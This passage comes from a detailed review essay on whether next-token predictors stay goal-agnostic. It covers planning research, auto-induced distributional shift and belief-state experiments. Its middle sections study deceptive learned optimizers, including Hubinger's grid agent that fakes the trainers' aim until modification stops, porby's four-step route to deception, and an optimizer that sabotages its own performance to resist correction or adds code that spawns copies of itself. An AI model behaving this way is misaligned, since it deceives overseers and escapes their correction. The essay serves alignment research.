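Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, identify a third source of learning, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature helps at one position, the network may also compute it at others where it does nothing. They prove that the whole gradient splits into parts for circuit sharing, pre-caching and the direct signal from the next token.

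They applied the method to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. In a given position, some squares have no bearing on which moves are legal next, but the network represents them anyway. The direct signal made no clear contribution to these representations (the 95% interval for its influence ran from −4.69 to 2.74). Pre-caching contributed between 0.55 and 3.05, and circuit sharing between 2.93 and 9.91. The network also represented these squares less accurately than the squares that affected which moves were legal next.

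This counts against the idea that training reliably removes whatever is irrelevant to the current prediction. A network can keep computing a feature in contexts where it has no use, because the same weights compute it in contexts where it helps. The state of a square on a board isn't a goal, though, and these features do help with predictions elsewhere. None of the three parts of the gradient would reinforce something that helped nowhere.

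#### Planning a word in advance

Researchers have recently looked for plans inside trained language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write both that word and a suitable lead-up. In one task the model completes "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is right because "accountant" follows. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All did well when the answer was "a", but only the largest reliably produced "an" when it was needed.

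The largest model contained features for "accountant" that raised the probability of "an". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in the models that had failed made it much more likely. Some of the smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In rhyming couplets, the models often identified the rhyme early but seldom built the line towards it. The main experiments used models trained further after pretraining, so they are only indirect evidence about base models.

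Planning of this kind is compatible with unbiased prediction. If the next noun is "accountant" with probability 0.7 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3, the correct probability for "an" is 0.7. A predictor has to anticipate the noun to get this right, so looking ahead lowers its loss on the current word. A predictor with the motive porby describes would give "an" more than 0.7 if the text after "an" were easier to predict. Hanna and Ameisen measured whether models chose the right article and what caused the choice, but their measurements don't show whether the probabilities were biased in this way.

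How far ahead models compute depends on the task and the architecture. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that when a model had learned an artificial grammar, its internal states carried information about only the next few tokens. They carried much more information about distant tokens in a path-finding task where working backwards from the goal helps. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in all three model families it examined, larger models held readable information about later tokens, but whether that information affected the output varied with scale and architecture. Reading a future word from a network's internal states therefore doesn't by itself show that the network is using a plan.

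### The same loss with a different training algorithm

A predictor trained on fixed text cannot benefit from influencing later data. When a predictor's outputs affect its later data, whether it learns to exploit that effect can depend on the training algorithm. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) designed a very small test of this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero next time, which makes it perfectly predictable.

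Predicting just over 0.5 adds 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number. This is the trade porby describes, in which a learner makes a worse prediction now so that later ones are easier. If the first number's variance is more than 0.25, the trade lowers the learner's average loss over time.

Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to make the high prediction, because each update used the error on the current numbers and pulled the prediction back towards zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to predict more than 0.5. The loss function hadn't changed, but a learner that kept its prediction high had easier numbers to predict by the time the learners were compared, so population-based training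 copied its weights.

Population-based training sometimes failed the test even when it compared the learners after every step, so a longer time horizon wasn't the only cause. A learner that made a high prediction at one step had probably made one at the step before, so high predictions tended to coincide with easy numbers. In a second test, the researchers used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, gave up immediate reward in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to value only immediate reward and used no outer loop. Because its successive moves were correlated, its estimate of the current move's value wrongly included the benefit of the previous move.

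Context swapping is a simple remedy that rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner's choices benefit whichever learner comes next. With it, the results of both tests were close to those of plain training, except that some small populations still made the trade up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing readers an article changes both their interests and how often they return. In that simulation, population-based training gave more accurate predictions but changed readers' interests faster and further. Among the more accurate learners, population-based training caused larger changes than plain training at the same accuracy.

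These are toy systems, and the researchers built the influence on later data into them. The results still support porby's view that next-token training on fixed text is unusually restrictive. On fixed text, even population-based training would have nothing to exploit, because no learner's predictions affect the text that it or any other learner will see. But the results also show that the loss function alone doesn't guarantee this protection. A developer who compared versions of a model by how well each predicted its own users' behaviour would be running an outer loop like the one in the recommender, even if every version was trained by plain gradient descent.

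### Drift towards the ideal

*One path to coherence* argues that if training produces a nearly ideal predictor with a slight preference about the world, that preference is more likely to shrink than to grow and take over as the system becomes more consistent. A predictor already has an enormous number of conditional preferences, one for each kind of context. Extending the stray preference to every context would conflict with nearly all of them, while making it conditional too would conflict with very few. If whatever makes the system more consistent also favours simple changes, an almost-ideal predictor should move towards the ideal.

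The chess model behaves like this under continued training. If s drifts from 0 to 0.2 while c is 2.2, the gradient for s is about 0.018, so gradient descent lowers s again. This is ordinary loss minimization, and it works because both games are still in the data. For the argument about coherence to apply where the loss doesn't constrain the network, some other process must make the system more consistent. Once training on text stops, the weights of a base model don't change, so nothing makes it more or less coherent. If developers train it further on a different objective, any pressure toward coherence comes from that objective, which may well favour a preference about the world.

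porby makes some of these concessions in the post itself. A footnote says that the argument doesn't claim that training a predictor naturally converges to the ideal, although porby suspects that there are ways to get close enough. Agents that begin with badly scrambled preferences could end up almost anywhere. The pull is also weaker for predictions that influence what they predict, because a goal can operate there without contradicting many other preferences. Those happen to be the cases in which even the exact ideal may not be goal agnostic. The claim about simplicity is unproven as well. In the model with three weights, a leftover preference at s = 0.67 is perfectly stable under the loss, and only something extra such as weight decay would move it towards zero.

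In the post, porby had a hard time finding a path by which a small chance preference grows into goal-directed behaviour without pressure from outside the system. Such pressure isn't hard to find, though. The competition for resources that porby mentions could act on the program around a model and leave the model itself unchanged. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, selection acted on the weights themselves, because population-based training copied whole networks according to their results. Developers also apply selection when they keep whichever versions perform best on long practical tasks, and nothing in next-token training would counteract that selection once the training has ended.

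## Optimizers that may form inside a trained predictor

Gradient descent can correct an aim that makes a network's predictions worse, but it has far less to correct if the aim gives the network a reason to predict well, as in a deceptive learned optimizer. People also describe two more ordinary things as agents inside a model, and it helps to separate these from deceptive optimizers before asking how likely training is to produce one.

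### Three kinds of inner agent

Suppose the context is the record of a chess game in which White, a strong player, is about to move. Strong players sacrifice a knight 70% of the time in positions like this one.

A network might predict White's next move in a chess game by searching. It could compare a few continuations internally, find that a sacrifice wins, and give it a probability of 0.7. If White were a beginner, the same search might show that the winning line is hard to see, and the network would lower the probability, because it uses the search result only as evidence about the next token.

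Planning by a simulated character is different from optimization by the network itself. If the network generates the rest of a chess game, White's moves will fit together into an attack. The character playing White wants to win that game, and this aim disappears when the context contains no such character.

An optimizer with its own aim would pursue the same aim in every context. For example, it might try to get as many computers as possible to run copies of it. This optimizer would also give the sacrifice a probability of 0.7, because a worse prediction would lead gradient descent to change it. It would act on its aim only where it expected to gain from that.

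| Kind | Chess record | Recipe | Request for server code, after training has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the current prediction | Looks for strong moves | Has little to search for | Works out what a good programmer would write |
| Planning by a simulated character | White plans an attack | The cook plans a dinner | The programmer plans a working server |
| Optimizer with its own aim | Predicts correctly to avoid correction | Predicts correctly to avoid correction | Adds code that starts more copies of the model |

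Only the optimizer with its own aim has an unconditional preference about the world, which porby's definition of goal agnosticism rules out. The search and the character change their targets with the context. A character can still be dangerous. In the *FAQ*, porby says that whatever keeps a model close to plain prediction doesn't protect its characters, and that careless, strong optimization of a character would probably end badly.

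The term "mesa-optimizer," or learned optimizer, covers more than one kind of system. Hubinger and colleagues use it for a whole network that runs an optimization process, and they warn readers not to picture a separate agent inside the network. By their definition, a network that searches for good chess moves in order to predict them could qualify, even if its objective matches the one it was trained on.

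### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Training will produce search only if search improves predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that predicting human text can take more skill than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever wrote "8,633 = 89 × 97" could choose the primes and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict what follows the equals sign. Similarly, predicting which mistake a person will make requires knowing that person well, even though anyone can make a mistake. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if such models ended up thinking the way people do.

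Paul Christiano agreed that perfect prediction would take far more than human ability, but said the loss alone doesn't determine how a model thinks before it reaches that point. A model might think hard *in order to* predict what a person would write, or it might reach good answers *by* predicting the steps of a person who is thinking. With the chess record, the first would be search inside the network and the second would be planning by White. One could test for the second by asking a model directly how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict someone reasoning about the story step by step. If the reasoning gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from the simulated reasoner.

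He also doubted that we can infer much about real models from the difficulty of perfect prediction. In his example, people play rock, paper, scissors after seeing an encrypted version of the opponent's move. A player must break the encryption to win every game, but can win a third of them without learning to do so. Likewise, a network that can't factor large numbers does slightly worse on a few web pages, which barely changes its average loss.

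### When training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when a learned optimizer pays off. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of remaining options. The environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own strategy. Training can spend the budget on tuning the network for each situation, or on building a network that does x bits of optimization itself when it runs. If building such a network costs f(x), each situation receives

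(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose, with invented values, that training supplies P = 10,000 bits of optimization. Devoting x of them to search adds f(x) = √x bits in every situation, and the rest are divided evenly among the kinds of situation. With 10 kinds, the best choice is x = 25, which gives 1,002.5 bits per situation, compared with 1,000 without search. With 1,000 kinds, the best choice is to devote all 10,000 bits to search, which gives 100 bits per situation instead of 10. Diverse environments therefore favour networks that search.

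Text is extremely diverse, but the formula assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another. This is clearly false of language, where grammar and common facts help nearly everywhere. The formula seems to fit chess records, proofs and puzzles much better than it fits ordinary prose.

The same paper lists several other conditions that favour search. A short search procedure can replace a long list of memorized answers, just as a general method for solving mazes may be shorter than a list of the turns in one very long maze. This favours search when a network has limited capacity or training is biased towards simple solutions. Predicting people also favours search, because people plan, and a network that can reason about someone else's plans may be able to reuse the same machinery to make its own. Next-token prediction meets this condition about as fully as any task could.

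Other conditions make an optimizer less likely to form. A network that must answer quickly has little time to search, so training may do the search in advance and store the results as rules of thumb. Gradient descent also needs a path along which the network improves fairly steadily, and a partly formed search algorithm may not help the network predict at all.

On balance, these conditions make some internal search likely in a strong predictor, and porby expects it too. They give much less reason to expect an aim that stays the same across contexts. The formula for N situations doesn't require the x bits of optimization to serve anything except the prediction at hand.

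### How much room a network has

A planner with its own aim would also need enough internal space to plan. In the *FAQ*, porby worries about designs with too much of it, the extreme case being the network that contains a fantasy world. Ordinary transformers have less. One with 100 layers can do many things in parallel, but it can carry out only about 100 steps in sequence for each token. Reading its internal states from earlier tokens doesn't lengthen the sequence, because each layer can use only what lower layers have computed.

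Generating text removes this limit. Each new token goes back in as input, so 1,000 tokens of written reasoning allow up to 100,000 sequential steps. Each pass through the network is linked to the next only through a visible token, which can carry at most 15.6 bits with a vocabulary of 50,257. A long plan would therefore leave a trace in the text, though possibly in a code that no reader recognizes.

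A recurrent network, by contrast, passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a chain of computational steps can grow with the length of the text without appearing in it. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of memory to favour learned optimizers because it gives them time to finish long computations. They also consider memory that lasts from one training episode to another, which was purely hypothetical when they wrote. porby's reassurance about space therefore depends on the architecture, and it might no longer hold if a developer changed the design but kept the next-token loss.

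Long written reasoning mainly gives more room to simulated characters. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) say in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that trusting such reasoning means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting at each step. A commenter on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* imagined a model that imitates a committee of ten clever people talking at a thousand times normal speed, with internet access. The commenter argued that the committee could pursue a goal in the world very effectively even if the model had no aim of its own, and porby agreed. Pretraining on fixed text doesn't train the loop in which a model continues from its own written reasoning, but rewarding the model for the results of that reasoning does.

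### Evidence of internal search and planning

Some internal optimization takes surprisingly little machinery. Suppose a context gives pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) and then a new number x, and the task is to predict its partner. One could fit a line y = wx by gradient descent on half the squared error. Starting from w = 0, one step of size η gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction is

η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

This prediction is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by the product of its input and the new input. A simplified attention layer (without the usual rescaling of the weights) computes this kind of sum. If the context pairs input 1 with answer 2 and input 2 with answer 4, a step of size 0.2 gives a prediction of 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6 for input 3. More layers can take more steps.

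A network doing this would be optimizing to make the current prediction, and the line it fits would depend on the numbers in the context. The calculation shows that a transformer *can* work like this, but it doesn't show that large language models do.

Studies of planning within language models found the same kind of thing. Hanna and Ameisen's largest model represented "accountant" before writing "an", which helped it predict "an". Rhymes are slightly harder to classify. A poet chooses a rhyme and builds the line towards it, so a good predictor of poems has to represent the poet's plan. Here the network searches or anticipates to support planning by a character, the poet. A network that held information about distant steps in a path-finding task may have been searching backwards from the goal, but that goal came from the task in the context.

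Wu and colleagues' networks calculated sines in advance for later predictions, without any obvious search. The language models that acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers come closer to having an aim that persists across contexts, but nothing suggests that they planned to increase the number of cats. None of these results shows an optimizer with its own aim.

These experiments are only weak evidence that no such optimizers exist, because they looked for plans about the next few words or steps. An optimizer that acted on its aim only in rare circumstances would behave normally in all of them, and its misbehaviour would barely affect the loss. Finding that a model has knowledge its output doesn't show wouldn't prove deception, either. A base model that can spell may well continue a badly spelled letter with more spelling mistakes, because it is predicting a writer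 who can't spell.

### A route to a deceptive optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deception with an agent that runs through a small grid five times. The trainers want it to reach corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. They can modify it after each of the first two runs, but not later. If it goes to B in the first run, they change its aim and it never goes there again. If it goes to A in both runs, it keeps its aim and can reach B in the remaining three, so an agent that understands the setup does better by pretending to want A.

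For this to happen, the agent needs an aim that extends beyond the next update to its weights, enough knowledge of its training to tell what performs well, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Next-token training gives a network no direct reason to have such an aim. Knowing about its own training helps it predict text a little, for instance in papers about language models or text by other AIs. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore expects a predictor to remain unaware of its situation for longer than other systems would, though not forever. Training does eventually end, and the training text probably includes this fact.

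In the *FAQ*, porby describes what seems the most probable route from an ordinary predictor to a deceptive one:

1. Gradient descent finds that a good way to predict is to build an optimizer whose target is very easy to change.
2. Further training strengthens this optimizer until a large share of all predictions depends on it.
3. It becomes capable enough to be aware of its training, although it doesn't use this ability yet.
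4. Its target changes from "predict X" to "pursue Y, and predict X in training because that helps", too quickly for gradient descent to push back.

#### Would the optimizer be easy to redirect?

porby strongly doubts that good prediction leads to an optimizer of this kind. The best answer is that people have many different goals, and a predictor has to work out how each of them would act. A general planner that takes the goal as an input could save a lot of space. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes a similar point when it warns that gradient descent might repurpose the machinery for predicting people's long-term plans, especially if developers add reinforcement learning later.

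Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote Beren Millidge's objection that such flexibility is inefficient. A planner that works for any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and can't take shortcuts that suit a particular task. This is a good objection for a network with one task, but it is weaker for a predictor of internet text, which must handle a vast range of goals. Still, a planner that takes its goal from each context is quite different from one that keeps the same goal in every context.

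#### Could the target change fast enough?

An aim that formed before the network could hide it would cause errors, so training would weaken it. Hubinger and colleagues think that even later, an optimizer that pursues both its own aim and the training objective is unstable, because its compromises still worsen its performance. It must either come to share the training objective or focus entirely on performing well. In the second case, its own aim no longer affects its outputs in training, so gradient descent puts little pressure on that aim to change.

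One answer to porby is therefore that the change needn't be sudden. If the network is already capable enough to infer that good predictions would serve Y, each small step towards Y could leave its predictions unchanged, so gradient descent wouldn't counteract it. Similarly, part of a general preference remained in the three-weight chess model even when its predictions were perfect.

But training wouldn't favour new aims either. A leftover preference in the chess model was there from the beginning, whereas a new aim would have to arise by drift or as a side effect of something useful. porby thinks gradient descent is very unlikely to stumble on a deceptive solution far from ordinary prediction. The answer shows that a gradual route could exist, but gives no reason why training would follow it.

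#### Would deception cost accuracy?

A deceptive optimizer has to predict the text and also work out whether it is safe to act on its aim. porby doubts that it could do both without predicting worse. Hubinger and colleagues agree that the extra work takes computation, but suggest that the amount could be small compared with what a difficult task requires.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an internal optimizer's extra work takes up 0.1% of a network's capacity. If the network's limited size adds 0.1 nats per token to the loss, and this part shrinks with size N as N^−0.3, losing that capacity adds about 0.00003 nats. This increase is tiny, but it applies in every context, whereas rare misbehaviour raises the loss only where it occurs. Continued training would tend to remove the extra work if it could do so gradually. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it might not be able to, since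 a slightly wasteful solution can be a local optimum that is hard to leave. They also speculate that a deceptive optimizer could make itself perform worse whenever training altered its aim, and so steer later updates away from such changes.

None of these answers makes the route look likely, and porby would be "pretty surprised" if a predictor failed this way. But nobody has tested the whole route. porby would like people to try to produce such an optimizer in small networks, but isn't sure how they could do it without contriving the result.

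### Is prediction a simple aim?

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers which kind of network training would produce if several fitted the data equally well, under two views of inductive bias. If the result depends heavily on the order in which the network learns things, the network may first acquire a rough substitute for the intended aim. It may then come to understand its training before that substitute is corrected, and deception becomes a way to perform well. If the order matters little, training may tend to produce deceptive networks because their aims can be very simple.

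*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that both pictures are less worrying for predictors. Both depend on the intended aim being hard to learn, but prediction is easy to specify for a network that already has a good model of the world. As an invented example, suppose that, given such a model, the simplest long-term aim takes 20 bits to describe, prediction takes 22, and satisfying human preferences takes 300. If each extra bit halves a solution's weight, the simplest aim outweighs prediction by only 4 to 1, but human preferences by 2²⁸⁰ to 1. The paper calls prediction the easiest inner alignment problem its authors know of.

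Their main reservation concerns the "camera", their term for the process that turns the world into training data. For a language model, this includes which websites someone collected and how they filtered the text. A predictor needs a rule for extending this process to new situations, such as a future in which nobody collects web pages. If that rule took another 15 bits in the example, the simplest long-term aim would outweigh prediction by 2¹⁷, or about 131,000 to 1.

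A deceptive network might avoid this disadvantage by working out, in each situation, which rule would give it the most power. A predictor could also avoid it by considering every process that might have produced its data, but this brings back the malign prior problem. The paper suggests collecting data as simply as possible as one remedy.

The comparison leaves out the computation that deception needs. Even if a deceptive predictor's weights don't store a separate description of the training objective, it must still find that objective in its model of the world and work out how to satisfy it. Whether this makes a deceptive predictor more or less likely depends on how strongly training penalizes long descriptions and how strongly it penalizes extra computation. Hubinger and his co-authors say they are uncertain about what such models look like inside, and expect that only examining the models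 will resolve the question.

People may want to use a predictor to find out what would happen in situations that never occur, but they can't check those answers directly. Spot checks on real events help only if a deceptive model can't identify which answers people will check. The paper therefore favors preventing deceptive models from forming over trying to contain them.

### Counting the possible aims

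*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes a common argument that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to deception in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. A model that performs well without deception needs a fairly specific aim, whereas a deceptive model can have almost any long-term aim, because performing well in training serves nearly all such aims. More of the possible solutions are therefore deceptive, and other things being equal, training should find one of them. Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, in which the number of ways to end up deceptive is only a reason to take the possibility seriously.

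Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They describe a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems, even though astronomically many functions fit those 992 answers and get most of the others wrong. Training can also find bad solutions. When researchers rewarded an image classifier for failing on new data, the resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the test. Ordinary training from a nearby region of weights reached 98.5% on the test.

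This is a strong objection to counting solutions as if each were equally likely. Several commenters replied that nobody should count them that way. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so they should count for more, and a count adjusted in this way correctly predicts that networks generalize. The argument then depends mainly on which solutions training favours, not on how many aims are possible.

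The comparison with overfitting has another weakness. A network that has memorized its training text does badly on held-out text, but a deceptive optimizer would do well on it. Good results on held-out text therefore show that training avoids memorization, but don't directly show that it avoids deceptive optimizers. One commenter mentioned a game in which a trained agent ran to the right instead of looking for a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels fixed this. An optimizer that was deliberately performing well in training would have collected the moved coins too, though nothing suggests that this simple agent was capable of that strategy.

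Belrose and Pope also give direct reasons to think that training disfavours deception. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning about when to deceive. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, whereas a deceptive optimizer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle clues. They put the probability that future AI systems will spontaneously start scheming at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith replied that evidence of this kind would matter more than any counting argument, but that Belrose and Pope hadn't yet worked it out in detail. He also thinks the extra reasoning that deception requires counts against it more than simple aims count in its favour.

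They also question whether an internal objective would give a network an aim about the world. For example, a hospital program might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, it might tell staff to keep cleaning the room and never operate. It wouldn't necessarily plot to prevent lawsuits, because the classifier has learned only simple features of past plans. So internal search and an explicit score aren't enough by themselves to give a system an aim about the world. The example is less reassuring about a system whose scoring process models the world as well as its planner does.

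Carlsmith assumes that a highly capable model, trained on varied, long tasks, understands its situation and performs well because it is pursuing some goal. He then argues about which goal that is. For base models, the most important part of his argument is the assumption that the model has a goal, because a next-token predictor might perform as well without pursuing any goal across contexts. Counting the possible goals gives no estimate of how likely that is.

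## How trained language models compare with the ideal predictor

Nobody knows the true conditional distribution of ordinary text, so researchers can't compare a large language model with it directly. They can compare a model with the true distribution if they generate the training text themselves, from a source simple enough that they can calculate every correct probability.

### Belief states in small transformers

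One such source is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. A predictor sees only the tokens, so to predict as well as possible, it has to work out how likely the machine is to be in each state and revise those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every token. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a machine that emits 0, then 1, then 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle. If the first two digits are 01, the random digit must come next. If they are 10, the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The third digit therefore has a 50% chance of being 0 in both cases. If it is 0, the fourth digit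 is certain to be 0 after 010 and 1 after 100. A predictor that had kept only its probabilities for the third digit could not tell which case it was in, so it could not predict the fourth.

The researchers trained small transformers on text from machines of this kind and looked for the belief states in the residual stream, the running set of internal numbers that a transformer keeps at each token. They fitted a linear map from those numbers to the correct belief state for each context. For a machine called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, the correct belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The linear map recovered the same fractal from the network's final layer. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among contexts,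 the map could no longer recover them.

Their second machine emits two random bits and then a third bit that the first two determine. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between next-bit probabilities much less well (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions it did not need for the next bit but would need later. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

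This is good evidence that gradient descent can find something close to the ideal predictor's method. It could have found a different one, since someone has built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. However, the machines had at most five states, and a realistic source of text would have far more states than a transformer has internal numbers, so a large model would have to compress any belief states it represents. Shai and colleagues also didn't test how the network updates the belief states they found.

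### How attention distorts the updating

Bayes' rule works through a text one token at a time, with each update starting from the last. Attention doesn't work like this, because it adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 cope with the mismatch. The attention layer, they found, starts from the overall frequencies of the hidden states and adds a separate correction for each token, as if the others weren't there:

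belief ≈ P(state) + Σ [P(state | one earlier token) − P(state)]

In one of their settings, Mess3 stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. After a single A, the exact probability that the machine is in the A state is 0.60, and the sum also gives 0.60. After two As in a row, the exact probability is 0.73 and the sum gives 0.75. After five, the figures are 0.81 and 0.90. The sum is too high because each A adds to it as if it were fresh evidence, although the earlier As had already made the A state likely.

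The next part of the network processes each position separately and brings these approximate beliefs close to the exact ones. The researchers could predict the attention pattern in some detail but have not fully explained this last step.

The machine's settings determine how much an old token should influence the prediction. Each step back multiplies the token's correction by 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each other state. With x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, so the influence fades. With x = 0.5 the machine never stays in the same state, and the factor is −0.5. A recent A then makes the A state less likely at the next step, more likely at the one after, and so on. Attention weights can't be negative, so a transformer with a single attention head can't reproduce this alternation, and its predictions were clearly worse. Adding a second head solved the problem, with one head handling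 the positive corrections and the other the negative ones.

The single-head network shows that systematic errors are not enough to establish that a network has a goal. The researchers could predict from the arithmetic of attention when this network's errors would occur, and adding a second head removed them. The outcome of the text does not explain the errors, although an observer who saw only the outputs could describe them as a persistent preference for some tokens over others.

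### Predictions that drift

Large models are harder to test because the process that generated their training text is unknown. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, avoided this problem by checking the martingale property, which Bayesian prediction must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. In their example, a clinical trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. The prediction for patient 51 should be the same as for patient 100. It should also stay the same, on average, if the model first makes up results for some of the missing patients and then predicts from the longer list, because made-up results contain no new information.

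A coin of unknown bias illustrates the property. If all biases are equally likely at first, then after three heads in four tosses the probability of another head is 4/6, or 2/3. An imagined fifth toss would raise this estimate to 5/7 if it came up heads, which has probability 2/3, and lower it to 4/7 if it came up tails. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as the estimate before the toss.

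Suppose a network always overstates the chance of heads by 0.05. Its first estimate is 0.717. After one imagined toss its average estimate is 0.724, and the average keeps rising with each further toss, because the imagined tosses include too many heads and the network learns from them.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with simple artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The martingale property could hold over short runs of data generated by the models, but over longer runs the predictions drifted. The models' uncertainty also failed to shrink with more data as Bayes' rule requires. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in the prompt in a Bayesian way.

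The test compares a model with a statistician who models the clinical trial correctly, and that statistician isn't necessarily the right predictor of what people write. A model that fails still defines a consistent distribution over whole texts, as every model that predicts one token at a time does, but it treats the hundredth patient differently from the fifty-first. The ideal predictor of internet text might fail too, since people who write out lists don't produce exchangeable data. Someone inventing coin tosses, for example, may avoid long runs of heads.

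#### Small errors in long texts

Drift also matters for generated text more broadly, because errors too small to affect the loss much can add up once a model's output becomes its input. Suppose human writing switches between clear passages, where the loss is 1 nat per token, and muddled ones, where it is 4. A clear passage turns muddled with probability 1% at each token, and a muddled one turns clear with probability 10%. In the long run, 9% of tokens are muddled and the average loss is 1.27 nats per token (ignoring the small loss from predicting the switches). A network that estimates the probability of turning muddled as 2% has an excess loss of only 0.003 nats per token on human text. In the text it generates, however, 17% of tokens are muddled and the average loss is 1.50 nats per token, an increase about 80 times as large as the excess loss on human text.

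If a network biased its words to make later ones easier to predict, the motive porby considers, its text should drift toward being more predictable. A drift toward less predictable text is therefore evidence against that motive. Text that gets stuck in repetition is ambiguous, because it could come from that motive or from the network overestimating how often people repeat themselves.

### When training misses the correct predictor

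The networks discussed so far either came fairly close to the right answer or failed because of their architecture. Training can also fail to find a predictor that the architecture could express. Bachmann and Nagarajan raised this problem in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), and a simple maze shows how it can arise.

Suppose each text describes a building with five corridors leading from the entrance, names the room that contains the exit, and then lists the ten rooms on the way there. Each room after the first is easy to predict from the one before it, because it is the next room along the corridor. Only the first room is hard to predict, because finding it requires tracing the right corridor back from the exit.

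During training the network always sees the correct earlier rooms, so it can learn to follow corridors and get nine of the ten predictions right without using the exit. Those nine predictions then provide no further signal, and the network has to learn the backward search from its errors on the first room alone. If it doesn't, it gives each of the five corridors a probability of 0.2. Its excess loss on the first room is then ln 5, or 1.61 nats, an average of 0.16 nats per token over the route. When it generates a route, it picks a corridor at random and follows it confidently, reaching a dead end four times out of five.

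The network fails because gradient descent can't easily reach the correct predictor, even though that predictor still has the lowest loss. In this case the failure also looks nothing like pursuit of a goal, since the network has no bias toward any corridor and would be equally wrong wherever the exit was.

### Telling an aim from an error

porby's argument says that a predictor with a goal would have to bias some of its probabilities. It doesn't follow that a biased predictor has a goal. Every trained network is biased somewhere, for reasons as dull as a missing attention head.

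*Using predictors in corrigible systems* proposes some ways to look for bias that serves a purpose. The simplest cuts real texts in half, has the model write a new second half for each, and rates the real and generated endings with a scoring function that represents a possible goal. If the model's endings consistently score higher, the model may be pursuing that goal. porby suggests scoring the endings on predictability first, since a predictor that had acquired any goal might well have acquired that one. A more efficient version would train a second network to estimate how much each possible next token helps a given goal, then check whether the model's prediction errors favor the tokens that help.

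Nobody can test every possible goal, as porby acknowledges. Researchers can also find goals that aren't there. If they try 1,000 scoring functions and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time, about 50 will look like goals by chance. Ordinary errors will add more. For example, the network that wrote too many muddled passages would score unusually on any function related to clarity.

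In the earlier story, the next word was certain after "and" and uncertain after "but". A network that gives "and" a probability of 0.65 instead of the correct 0.60 might be trying to make the next word easier to predict, or it might just overestimate "and". A better test would add contexts where "but" leads to the certain word and "and" to the uncertain one. A network that was trying to make the next word easier to predict would overestimate "but" in these contexts, whereas one with a habit of overestimating "and" would still do so. The test would need many such contexts, because the network might have learned a separate habit for each kind. But if the bias consistently favoured the word with the more predictable continuation, it would be hard to explain as an error.

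### How much prompting a behaviour needs

porby has published one experiment on these questions, under the name Ross Nordby. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, measures how far a model is from a given behaviour by how much prompting it takes to produce it.

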